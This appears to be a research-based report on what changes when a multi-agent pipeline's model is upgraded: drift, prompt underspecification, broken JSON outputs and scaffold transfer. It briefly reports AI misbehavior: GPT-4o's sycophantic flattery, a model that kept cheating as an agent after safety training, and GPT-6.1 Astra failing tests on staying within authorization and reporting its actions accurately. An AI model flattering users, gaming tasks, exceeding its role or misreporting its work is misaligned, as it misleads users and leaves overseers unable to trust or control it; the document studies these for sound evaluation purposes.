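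In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behavior as harmful behavior. Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-4o, an older model, and found little change. Both models faced the same simulated user and grader, so these probably did not cause the reversal. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per date, but the reversal is hard to explain without a change in the model or the service around it.

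This change was an improvement, but it would still have mattered to an operator. If the shop's writer had used that alias, it might have agreed with customers' complaints in August and questioned them in October. The experiment tested chat with vulnerable users, so it didn't measure the size of such an effect in refund cases.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that how a model is accessed affects its behavior. They tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT's own interface and through the API that programs use. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API, even though OpenAI provides that API model so that people can test what ChatGPT users get. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behavior in ChatGPT. Because a pipeline calls its models through an API with its own prompts, reports about how a new version behaves in a chat app do not reliably predict how it will behave in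 the pipeline.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's answers drifted while its identifier stayed the same, and the researchers couldn't determine why. They recommend repeating some of the old questions before combining results from different dates. An operator could rerun a small set of cases each week so that a change in the service isn't later mistaken for an effect of the upgrade.

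In the same study, the noise floor differed between models. When researchers repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time, even though its prompts were repeated just days apart. An operator who moves from a consistent model to a more variable one therefore can't reuse the noise floor measured on the old model.

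### Values and safety scores across releases

Several studies have tracked a model family's answers to questions about values over a longer period. Kaplan cites one by Naser (2026), which traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan criticizes Naser's study, and similar work on deployed models, for not stating how small a change the measurements could detect.

*"Turning right"?* (2025) tested several versions of ChatGPT more than 3,000 times on an adapted version of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. Newer versions still scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but measurably further right than older ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families were widely scattered in early releases and more tightly clustered in later ones. If models become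 more consistent in this way, a shift between two versions should become easier to detect.

*The Moving Target* examines whether a safety score for one model version still holds for the next. It tests three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks, with three wordings of each prompt. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what the researchers would expect from chance. They altered most of the benchmarks, so the scores aren't comparable with published ones. This doesn't affect the practical conclusion that a safety score applies to the version tested, and that an operator shouldn't assume the next version would get the same score.

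An average over many safety tests can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan gave fine-tuned models questions about seven dispositions. The overall score did not change, even though two dispositions clearly shifted: whether a model seeks extra resources for itself, and whether it accepts human oversight. If the shop combines politeness, caution and honesty into one number, a more polite and less cautious checker could get the same score as before.

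In all these studies, researchers asked a model questions and examined its answers. Kang and colleagues found that an agent's actions may not match its answers. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. Further safety training on chat prompts made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

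### How newer models work as agents

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied agents' actions rather than their self-descriptions. They collected 345,667 recorded runs from public benchmarks, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds, and analyzed a balanced sample of 27,803.

Zhao and colleagues described each run with 318 measurements. Some recorded actions, such as how often the agent made a plan or how often analysis followed a tool call, and others counted types of words. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate and subtract the effects of the task and the scaffold on each measurement. They kept only the 79 measurements that were stable for one model on one task, held up across different tasks, and distinguished between models. They then grouped measurements that tended to rise and fall together, which produced six traits.

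The last two columns below give correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive number in the release-date column means newer models tend to score higher on the trait. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation with release date | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 0.42* | 0.38* |
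| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | −0.24* | 0.06 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | −0.36* | 0.00 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −0.68* | −0.31* |
| Energetic | Describes its own checking in a cheerful first person | −0.53* | −0.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "never", "all" and "always" | −0.06 | −0.11 |

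The names can mislead. "Responsible" measures how cooperative the agent's writing is, so the strong negative correlation means that newer models write less politely and cooperatively, not that they are less careful. "Planful" measures only the plans that the agent writes down, so a model whose provider withholds its reasoning could score low without planning less.

Most of these changes are in style and would not show up in a success rate. Being deliberate, talkative or energetic had no significant relationship with whether agents completed their tasks, but all three traits have declined in newer models. Models from the same company can differ widely. Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 are among the most energetic of the 80 models, and Claude Opus 4.8 is among the least. If the shop moved its writer from one of those earlier models to Opus 4.8 and kept the same prompt, customers might find the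 replies noticeably cooler.

The correlation Zhao and colleagues found between planning and success doesn't establish their conclusion that planning directly helps agents succeed. Newer models may both plan more and succeed more for separate reasons, and the researchers adjusted the traits, but not the success rates, for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted. The correlations with release date also compare models from many companies, so they show a general trend that any particular upgrade may go against.

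The researchers also gave the models a standard human personality questionnaire to answer about themselves. Their answers had almost no relationship with their measured traits. For example, agents that described themselves as more extraverted were no more energetic in their work (a correlation of 0.07). A new model's description of itself therefore can't replace observing how it works.

A new model may also take a different number of steps. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares 126 model-scaffold combinations on software tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold produced short, simple runs with weak models (a type that typically lasts about 10 turns) and longer, more deliberate runs with strong ones. Longer runs usually take more time and money, even if the final answer is equally good.

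Zhao and colleagues excluded runs with several agents, so the traits they report describe agents working alone. The shop's agents spend much of their time responding to one another, and a trait that is stable in a lone agent might weaken or strengthen when another agent's messages fill its prompt. The shop could test this by comparing behavioral fingerprints of each of its four agents before and after an upgrade.

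### Two versions that OpenAI withdrew

Providers also compare a new version with its predecessor before release. Two decisions by OpenAI show how much it matters which dispositions providers test.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

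OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

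The update generally did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve a release, and it went ahead because users had responded well. The shop could easily make the same mistake if it judged a new writer by customer ratings, because a writer that agreed with every complaint would score very well.

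At that time OpenAI also tested its models for deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress and rarely to block a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*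 (2026). One tested whether the model did only what it was authorized to do, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately.

Both dispositions matter in a pipeline because agents act on one another's reports. If the shop's researcher claimed to have checked an order it never opened, the writer and the checker would both rely on a false statement. If the writer could reach the payment tool and exceeded its role, it might pay a refund before the checker had seen the case. A provider's tests may catch such a decline before release, as they did here, but they can't cover every operator's tools and rules. The shop can test for both problems by comparing each agent's recorded tool calls with the agent's account of them and with the calls its role allows.

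## Why prompts and output formats stop working

Prompts can stop working after an upgrade even when the new model is better overall, mainly because no prompt states everything the operator wants. The operator came to rely on how the old model filled the gaps, and the new model fills them differently.

Suppose the prompt for the shop's writer agent asks for a polite reply and a refund amount that follows the policy. The old model also told customers how many days the payment would take, so nobody at the shop thought to put that in the prompt. The new model follows the prompt just as closely but leaves out the payment time, and customers start writing in to ask where their money is.

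*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. The paper attributes this partly to how developers write prompts. A developer starts with a short prompt, reads some outputs, and adds an instruction whenever something looks wrong. This corrects the old model's visible mistakes but doesn't reveal what the old model was getting right without an instruction.

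### How often unstated requirements fail

To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten. The researchers rotated which ten they stated so they could compare outputs with and without each requirement in the prompt. Scripts and an AI judge checked the outputs, and the judge's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

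Models often met requirements that the prompt didn't state. In 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. They did best on formatting, such as starting with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travelers about the weather. Operators are also likely to overlook these situational requirements, because a handful of sample outputs may not include the situations where they apply.

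The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (3, 3.1 and 3.3). For each update, they calculated how the success rate changed for every prompt and requirement. Most rates rose or barely moved, but 22.9% fell. The rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt didn't ask for them, and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

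The 22.9% probably includes some chance variation, since each task had only 100 test examples and one or two outputs could cause a small fall. Falls of more than 20% are much less likely to be due to chance. The exact rates may not hold for a current pipeline, because the models are old and each prompt produced only one answer. If each of the shop's four prompts left ten requirements unstated, a 5.9% rate would mean roughly two large falls per upgrade. Some might affect messages between agents, which customers never see and the shop may never have described in detail.

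### One update, four prompts

Two of the same researchers had studied the problem earlier, on models that are now obsolete. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labeling texts as toxic or non-toxic. The study treated each pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, and tested the ten resulting updates with four prompts on two collections of text.

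Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these combinations, and in most of those it fell by more than five percentage points. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Most of these regressions were not borderline cases, since in 63.8% of them the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

The same update often helped one prompt and hurt another. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 online comments for the March and June 2023 snapshots of `gpt-3.5-turbo`.

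| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, then the comment | 76.7% | 67.1% |
| The comment, then the short instruction | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Explanation of what counts as toxic, then the instruction and the comment | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Short instruction with two labeled examples, then the comment | 73.3% | 77.4% |

This happens partly because the short instruction is underspecified. It doesn't define "toxic", so the result depends on the model's default threshold for toxicity, which an update can change. Adding a definition or a pair of examples makes the result depend less on that default. Across all the updates, accuracy fell 75% of the time with the short instruction and 45% of the time with the version that included examples.

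The first two rows don't fit this explanation, because those prompts contain the same words in a different order. Language models tend to give more weight to the end of a prompt, and the update may have changed how strongly this model did so. A developer could not have predicted such a change by rereading the prompt.

Results also depended on the texts. The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` improved all four prompts on the online comments, by an average of 11.8 points, and worsened all four on a set of GitHub discussions, by an average of 16.8 points. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in the training method. The share of toxic texts in each set may explain why one score rose and the other fell. Of the 1,000 comments, 41 were toxic, compared with 74 of the 174 discussions, so a model that became less likely to label texts toxic would do better on the comments and worse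 on the discussions. Answering "non-toxic" every time would have scored 95.9% on the comments, better than any of the models.

The same could happen to the shop if most of its test cases are honest claims, because a checker that became more lenient might score higher while accepting more forged receipts. Ma and colleagues recommend defining regression tests over groups of similar cases, so the shop should report its results on forged receipts separately.

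### When old instructions have new effects

Even a stated instruction may have a different effect on a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 took them literally. According to the company's migration guide, Opus 4.7 also does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the checker to ask for a photo of broken headphones. The old checker also asked for photos of broken speakers, as the shop wanted, but a more literal model might ask only for photos of headphones.

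Tursio's search product turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. For example, a question about change "over time" implies that the results should be in date order, but GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step unless the prompt included an instruction to sort. OpenAI had warned developers in its GPT-4.1 guide that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred."

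Upgrades also change the length and tone of a model's output. *Building AI agents on shifting ground* (Ansorge, 2026) describes two upgrades at Parloa, which builds agents that answer customers' phone calls. GPT-4o was more conversational than GPT-3.5 and interpreted instructions differently, so the team reworked its prompts and added guardrails. GPT-4.1 then produced many more intermediate messages, and the team had to write new prompts to reduce them. Extra words matter more on a phone call than on a screen because the caller has to listen to all of them.

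Other problems come from corrections that developers wrote for the old model. Telling a careless model to check its work may have helped, but Claude Opus 5 does so by default, and Anthropic advises removing such instructions because they make it check too much. An instruction can also lose its effect. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating," but Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above. If the operator has set a low limit on total output, Fable 5.2 can spend all of it on thinking and return no text.

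A new model may also choose tools differently. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, and that this gives better results in most cases. In the shop, though, a researcher that inferred the delivery date instead of looking it up could give the checker a wrong date for the refund deadline. Opus 4.7 also started fewer subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) than Opus 4.6, but Opus 5 starts them more readily than earlier models. An instruction that encouraged delegation in Opus 4.7 could therefore cause too much of it in Opus 5. At high effort in a coding product, Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own work, so a pipeline with a separate checker might review the same work twice.

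These are a provider's general descriptions of its own models and include no measured rates, so an operator should treat them as a list of things to test.

### Output in the wrong field

A small change in the format of a model's output can have large effects when ordinary code reads that output. Many pipelines ask for output in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* retells one team's account of a failure caused by a format change. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* identifies the original as the VentureBeat article "When Claude changed, everything changed".

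The team's system turned requests from analysts and managers into calls to company databases and produced several hundred reports a month. For each request, the model returned an object with fields that included a description, the name of the call, and a `post_body` with the filters to apply. A request for first-quarter sales in the Northeast might have produced something like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Northeast sales by city, January to March 2026",
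  "api_call": "sales_volume",
  "post_body": {"region": "Northeast", "from": "2026-01", "to": "2026-03"}
}
```

The system had gone from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then 4.0 without trouble. After the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, some responses looked more like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Northeast sales by city. post_body: {region: Northeast, from: 2026-01, to: 2026-03}",
  "api_call": "sales_volume",
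  "post_body": {}
}
```

All the information was still there, and a person could easily read it, but the code took its filters only from `post_body`, which was now empty. Depending on the database, the call either failed with an error or returned sales for every region and year. The second outcome is worse because the user receives a report that looks normal.

Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes replied with a clarifying question. That might be good behavior in a chat, but this system had no way to pass a question to the user or save a half-finished request.

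The team concluded that its prompt had been underspecified all along. The prompt explained what each field was for, but it didn't require the description to be in ordinary language or forbid it from containing the other fields. Three earlier model versions had followed both rules anyway. The Executive Brief article is a second-hand account of one system and says only that a "meaningful percentage" of requests failed, but it shows how several trouble-free upgrades can give an operator too much confidence in a prompt.

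Smaller differences can also break code. Anthropic warns that since Opus 4.6, its models may write special characters differently inside tool calls. A standard JSON parser handles both forms, but a script that searches the raw text for an exact string may not. With thinking turned off, Opus 5 can occasionally write a tool call as plain text, so the scaffold doesn't run the tool. Tursio found that GPT-4.1 simplified some column names, so they no longer matched the database, and that GPT-4.5-preview added messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's code couldn't interpret.

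Providers now offer a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that guarantees responses will match a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each may hold. The team in the VentureBeat account had not used such a feature. A schema that required a region and two dates in `post_body` would have ruled out the empty field, but it would not have stopped the model from copying the filters into the description, since a string can hold any text. If a user forgets to give dates and the schema requires them, the model can't return a question instead, so it may invent some. The shop could avoid this by adding a field where an agent can report missing information, along with code that sends such cases to an employee.

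After the failure, the team gave an example of a better test, which checks that the description contains no braces, web addresses or field names. Nobody had written that test earlier because nobody had expected the problem. Operators can anticipate more of these problems by finding every place where code relies on a model's output and asking what the code assumes about it. Serious Insights suggests giving the new model the system's code and prompts and asking it to find those assumptions, although the author has not tried this and warns that it could expose trade secrets.

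### Tursio's five-step migration

Tursio fixed its prompts by stating the rules they had left implicit. Its old prompt for extracting filters from a question had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and what to return when there are no filters, and it instructs the model to infer columns that the question only implies. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

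The company also built what it calls a migration testbed, a set of 110 questions based on hundreds of production workloads. The questions have three levels of difficulty. The hardest leave something implicit, such as a filter or a sort order, and include cases that failed during earlier model changes. Tripathi and colleagues describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Run the testbed on the new model and find the tasks that fail.
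2. Update the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Run the testbed again, repeating steps 2 and 3 until every test passes.
5. Run the regression tests for the current workload. If any fail, extend the testbed and start again.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. The estimate is the company's own, and some of the saving may reflect experience the team would have gained anyway. Abbas and colleagues warn about fitting prompts to the test cases, which could happen in step 4, so a final check on fresh cases would be worthwhile.

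Tursio is closer to a pipeline than the other systems studied here, since each user question triggers 33 model calls on average. Migration takes more work when there are more prompts. If the shop upgrades all four agents at once, it may have four prompts to repair, and a change to the researcher's prompt will alter what the writer receives. It would make sense to fix the earlier agents first, then retest the later ones on their new output.

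### Why stating everything doesn't solve the problem

Yang and colleagues found that models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. This limits how well writing down every missing requirement can prevent failures. When a prompt stated just one requirement, models satisfied it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also did worse on others that had no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81%.

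Newer models follow instructions better, so they can probably handle longer lists of them. But even one instruction added to correct a model's style can reduce an agent's ability, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so before its release in April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

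Yang and colleagues therefore propose choosing which requirements to state. They represent a prompt as a list $r$ of ones and zeros, with a one for each requirement it states, and search for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

where $n$ is the number of requirements and $f(r)$ is the average success rate on all of them, stated or not. With 20 requirements there are about a million possible prompts, so the software tries a few and uses the results to decide which to try next. On Llama 3.3, this raised average success by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. Another method, which rewrites the prompt using feedback on each requirement, raised it by 5.8%. The gains were uneven. On travel advice, both methods improved success by less than one percentage point.

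This solution can cause problems at the next upgrade, because the software drops requirements from the prompt when the current model satisfies them without an instruction, and a new model may not. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them on each new model, and then choosing again which to state. The shop's list would include telling customers how long a refund takes, whether or not the writer's current prompt mentions it.

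Software can do more of this work. OpenAI offers a tool that uses its coding agent, Codex, to move a project to GPT-5.5 by applying the changes recommended in the company's migration guide. But a general guide can't list requirements that exist only in one operator's expectations, so the operator still has to supply those and test the result. Tripathi and colleagues likewise suggest giving a language model the failed prompt and the prompting guide and asking for a new version, but they leave this to future work.

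Unlike a single agent, a pipeline can divide a long list of requirements among several prompts, an advantage that Yang and colleagues suggest but did not test. The shop could put its rules on tone in the writer's prompt and its rules on evidence in the checker's, so neither model has to follow all of them at once. If the agents run on different models, each prompt also needs its own corrections. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were written for.

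## Why agent scaffolds fitted to one model help less on the next

Besides prompts, a scaffold includes code that engineers write around the model, such as retries and step limits, often to correct the habits of the model they had at the time. If the shop's old researcher kept searching for the same order, someone may have added a rule that stops it after three identical searches. A new model without that habit gains nothing from the rule. The rule may even make it do worse by blocking useful repeated searches, such as checks on whether a pending payment has gone through.

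### How a scaffold becomes fitted to a model

Software can now do this fitting automatically. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that repair security flaws in software. In each round, the target model attempts 24 known flaws twice. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, searches the records for recurring failures and proposes edits to the instructions, tools and controls. The software keeps the edits only if they raise the success rate on separate tasks, and it doesn't change the target model itself.

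Every model started with the same basic scaffold, a single agent with a command line. The finished scaffolds differed because the models had failed in different ways:

- Gemma-4-31B got stuck. It repeated a command 23 times per run on average, and 45% of its runs hit a limit before it submitted a repair. Its new scaffold interrupts it after three repeated commands and makes it write down a hypothesis before each command.
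- Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, gave up too soon, typically after 16 steps. Its new scaffold includes a tool that rebuilds the program and tests the repair, and the instructions forbid the agent to finish until the test passes.
- GPT-OSS-120B kept corrupting files when it edited several lines at once, so its new scaffold includes a different editing tool.

On 200 new tasks, these changes raised the three models' success rates from 45.5% to 77.7%, from 4.8% to 40.8% and from 59.5% to 91.8%. But a correction that one model needs may not help another. Removing the rule against repeated commands from Gemma-4-E4B's scaffold didn't measurably change the model's success rate.

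### Scaffolds that lost their benefit

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scaffolds that automatic optimizers had fitted to a small closed model. It ran them unchanged with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 108 real issues from Python projects. The average benefit across the ten scaffolds was close to zero. With DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the basic scaffold, by up to 3.7 percentage points.

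This result is less dramatic than it sounds because most of the scaffolds had raised the original model's score by only one to four points, so there was little benefit to lose. Most of the individual differences are also small enough to be noise.

One scaffold was an exception. It raised Qwen's success rate by 7.1 points, from 13.9% to 21.0%, more than the 3.7 points it added for the model it was fitted to. Wang and colleagues compared all 108 of Qwen's runs with and without the scaffold. With the basic scaffold, Qwen edited code through shell commands, and quoting errors could stop a change from reaching the file. The new scaffold had an editing tool that bypassed the shell. Qwen used the tool in every run, and in all eight tasks it newly solved, a quoting error had previously blocked the change.

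Another scaffold, which mostly corrected the small model's own quirks, did nothing for Qwen. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixes for common tool errors transfer to other models, unlike fixes for one model's quirks. But the same editing tool did little for DeepSeek, which gained only 0.9 points. On a second benchmark, where agents don't send their edits through shell quoting, no scaffold produced a comparably large gain. So even a fix for a common error helps only if the error still occurs with the new model and on the task.

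Lbath and colleagues found larger effects in both directions. They took a scaffold fitted to Muse-Glimmer-30B and ran it with two other models. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell by 12.2 points, while Gemma-4-31B, a weaker model, improved by 24.5 points. A scaffold fitted to Gemma had raised its success rate by 32.2 points, which suggests that the fitting added about eight points.

That comparison probably overstates the value of fitting, because Claude Opus 5.5 built Gemma's own scaffold, while Muse-Glimmer built the transferred one. When Muse-Glimmer built a scaffold specifically for Gemma, the gain was 26.7 points, only about two more than with the transferred scaffold. Fitting mattered much more for GPT-OSS-120B. A scaffold that Muse-Glimmer built for it raised its success rate by 3.8 points, a result 16 points better than with the transferred scaffold.

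### Scaffolds that kept working

The experiment closest to the shop's situation had a more encouraging result. In *HarnessNet*, Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four agents to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. One agent received the input, two worked in parallel and one chose the next action. The researchers optimized the scaffold with Qwen3.5-9B in all four roles, then replaced the model in all four at once.

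| Model in all four roles | Model alone | Four agents, before optimization | Four agents, optimized for Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.9% | 16.5% | 69.7% |
| Ornith1.5-9B | 19.3% | 11.9% | 49.5% |
| Gemma4-8b-e4b | 8.3% | 9.2% | 68.8% |

The middle column shows that dividing the work among four agents did little by itself. Nearly all the gain came from the optimization, and much of it remained after the model changed. Ornith benefited much less than Gemma, even though Ornith is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma comes from a different family. An operator therefore can't assume that a scaffold will suit a new model just because that model is related to the old one.

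Qiu and colleagues describe the transfer as partial. They didn't optimize a scaffold for either replacement model, so nobody knows how much better those models could have done with one. They also tested only small models, on 109 short tasks.

In Park, Kim and colleagues' *AutoSaddler* (2026), an optimized scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on tasks in a simulated smartphone by 9 points, from 53.0% to 62.0%. The same scaffold raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 5.6 points. Because this was a downgrade, the result is better evidence about moving to a cheaper model than about moving to a stronger one.

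A scaffold fitted to a weaker model can also help a stronger one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) fitted scaffolds to a small Qwen3-Coder model for seven business tasks, including payroll audits and stock alerts. The scaffolds raised Qwen's average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, and that of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini also made better use of some parts of the scaffolds, following the instructions for multi-step calculations in 94% of its runs, compared with 31% for Qwen.

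Gemini's results varied a lot by task. About two-thirds of its total gain came from stock alerts, where its success rate rose from 51.7% to 94.4%, but its success rate fell by four points on budget approvals. Gemini had also proposed the scaffold edits, which may have made them easier for it to follow.

### Separating the model's improvement from the scaffold's

Gemini's result raises a question of definition, because the scaffold helped it but by much less than it had helped Qwen. Let $S(M,H)$ be the success rate of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, and let $H_0$ be a basic scaffold. The benefit of the fitted scaffold is then

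$$G(M) = S(M,H) - S(M,H_0)$$

and the effect of replacing $M$ with $M'$ while keeping $H$ is

$$S(M',H) - S(M,H) = [S(M',H_0) - S(M,H_0)] + [G(M') - G(M)]$$

The first bracket is the new model's advantage in the basic scaffold, and the second is the change in the scaffold's benefit. For the move from Qwen to Gemini, these are +55.2 and −39.6 points, so the success rate rises by only 15.6 points. Much of the lost benefit is unavoidable, because Gemini already succeeds 84.4% of the time in the basic scaffold and can't gain the 48.8 points that Qwen did.

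A ceiling can't explain the results of a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen on Gemini's successful runs. In the basic scaffold, this raised Qwen's success rate by 6.3 points, from 29.2% to 35.5%. In the fitted scaffold, the same kind of training lowered it by 14.9 points, from 78.0% to 63.1%. The fitted scaffold's advantage over the basic one therefore shrank by 21.2 points.

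The fine-tuned model still used the scaffold's tools and followed more of its calculation instructions than before, but planning errors rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of its serious failures. In one payroll audit, it found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until the run ended without a submission. Yu and colleagues attribute this to Qwen copying Gemini's way of planning without the skill to carry it out, while using a scaffold fitted to its old way. Provider upgrades don't usually involve this kind of training, but the result shows how a model can improve in a simple test and get worse in production.

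### What distinguishes the cases

The table lists gains over a basic scaffold, or over the model alone for Qiu and colleagues, in percentage points.

| Source | Scaffold fitted to | Model that received it | Gain for the original model | Gain for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ten scaffolds | Small closed model | Qwen3-Coder-480B, DeepSeek V3.2 | Mostly 1 to 4 | About 0 on average |
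| Lbath and colleagues | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | −12.2 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | +24.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Ornith1.5-9B | +57.8 | +30.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-8b-e4b | +57.8 | +60.6 |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +9.0 | +5.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +48.8 | +9.2 |
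| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The same model, fine-tuned | +48.8 | +27.6 |

The best explanation is that scaffolds transfer when they supply something the task requires and the new model lacks. The household simulation accepts only actions from a fixed list and ends each attempt after 15 steps. A scaffold that helps an agent work within those rules is useful to any model that can't do so alone. Muse-Glimmer gained nothing from its own scaffold because it already succeeded 87.5% of the time, but Gemma-4-31B lacked the repair procedures that the scaffold supplied.

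In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same optimized scaffolds with two strong models. On tasks involving several apps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 75.0% to 91.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol slipped from 96.4% to 94.6%, a drop of one scenario out of 56 that may be chance. On a chemistry task where both models had plenty of room to improve, DeepSeek gained 25 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.

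This explanation accounts better for a scaffold that fails to help than for one that does harm. GPT-OSS-120B had room to improve but still lost 12.2 points. A likely reason is that the transferred scaffold interfered with something the model already did well, as happened with the fine-tuned Qwen, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the scaffold was responsible.

None of these experiments tested the most common upgrade, from one version of a provider's model to the next. In the two closest experiments, the new models, Ornith and the fine-tuned Qwen, were further-trained versions of the old ones, and a little over half of the scaffold's benefit remained in each case. Two cases are too few to predict what the shop would see, and apart from Qiu and colleagues' pipeline, the transfer results come mainly from single agents.

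### Keep, strip down or re-optimize

Keeping the scaffold is a reasonable place to start, since in most of these cases the new model did better with it than without it. The shop can check by running its regression suite on the new model twice, once with the current scaffold and once with a basic one. Comparing only the old and new pipelines can miss a scaffold that is holding the new model back, because a much better model may still improve the results.

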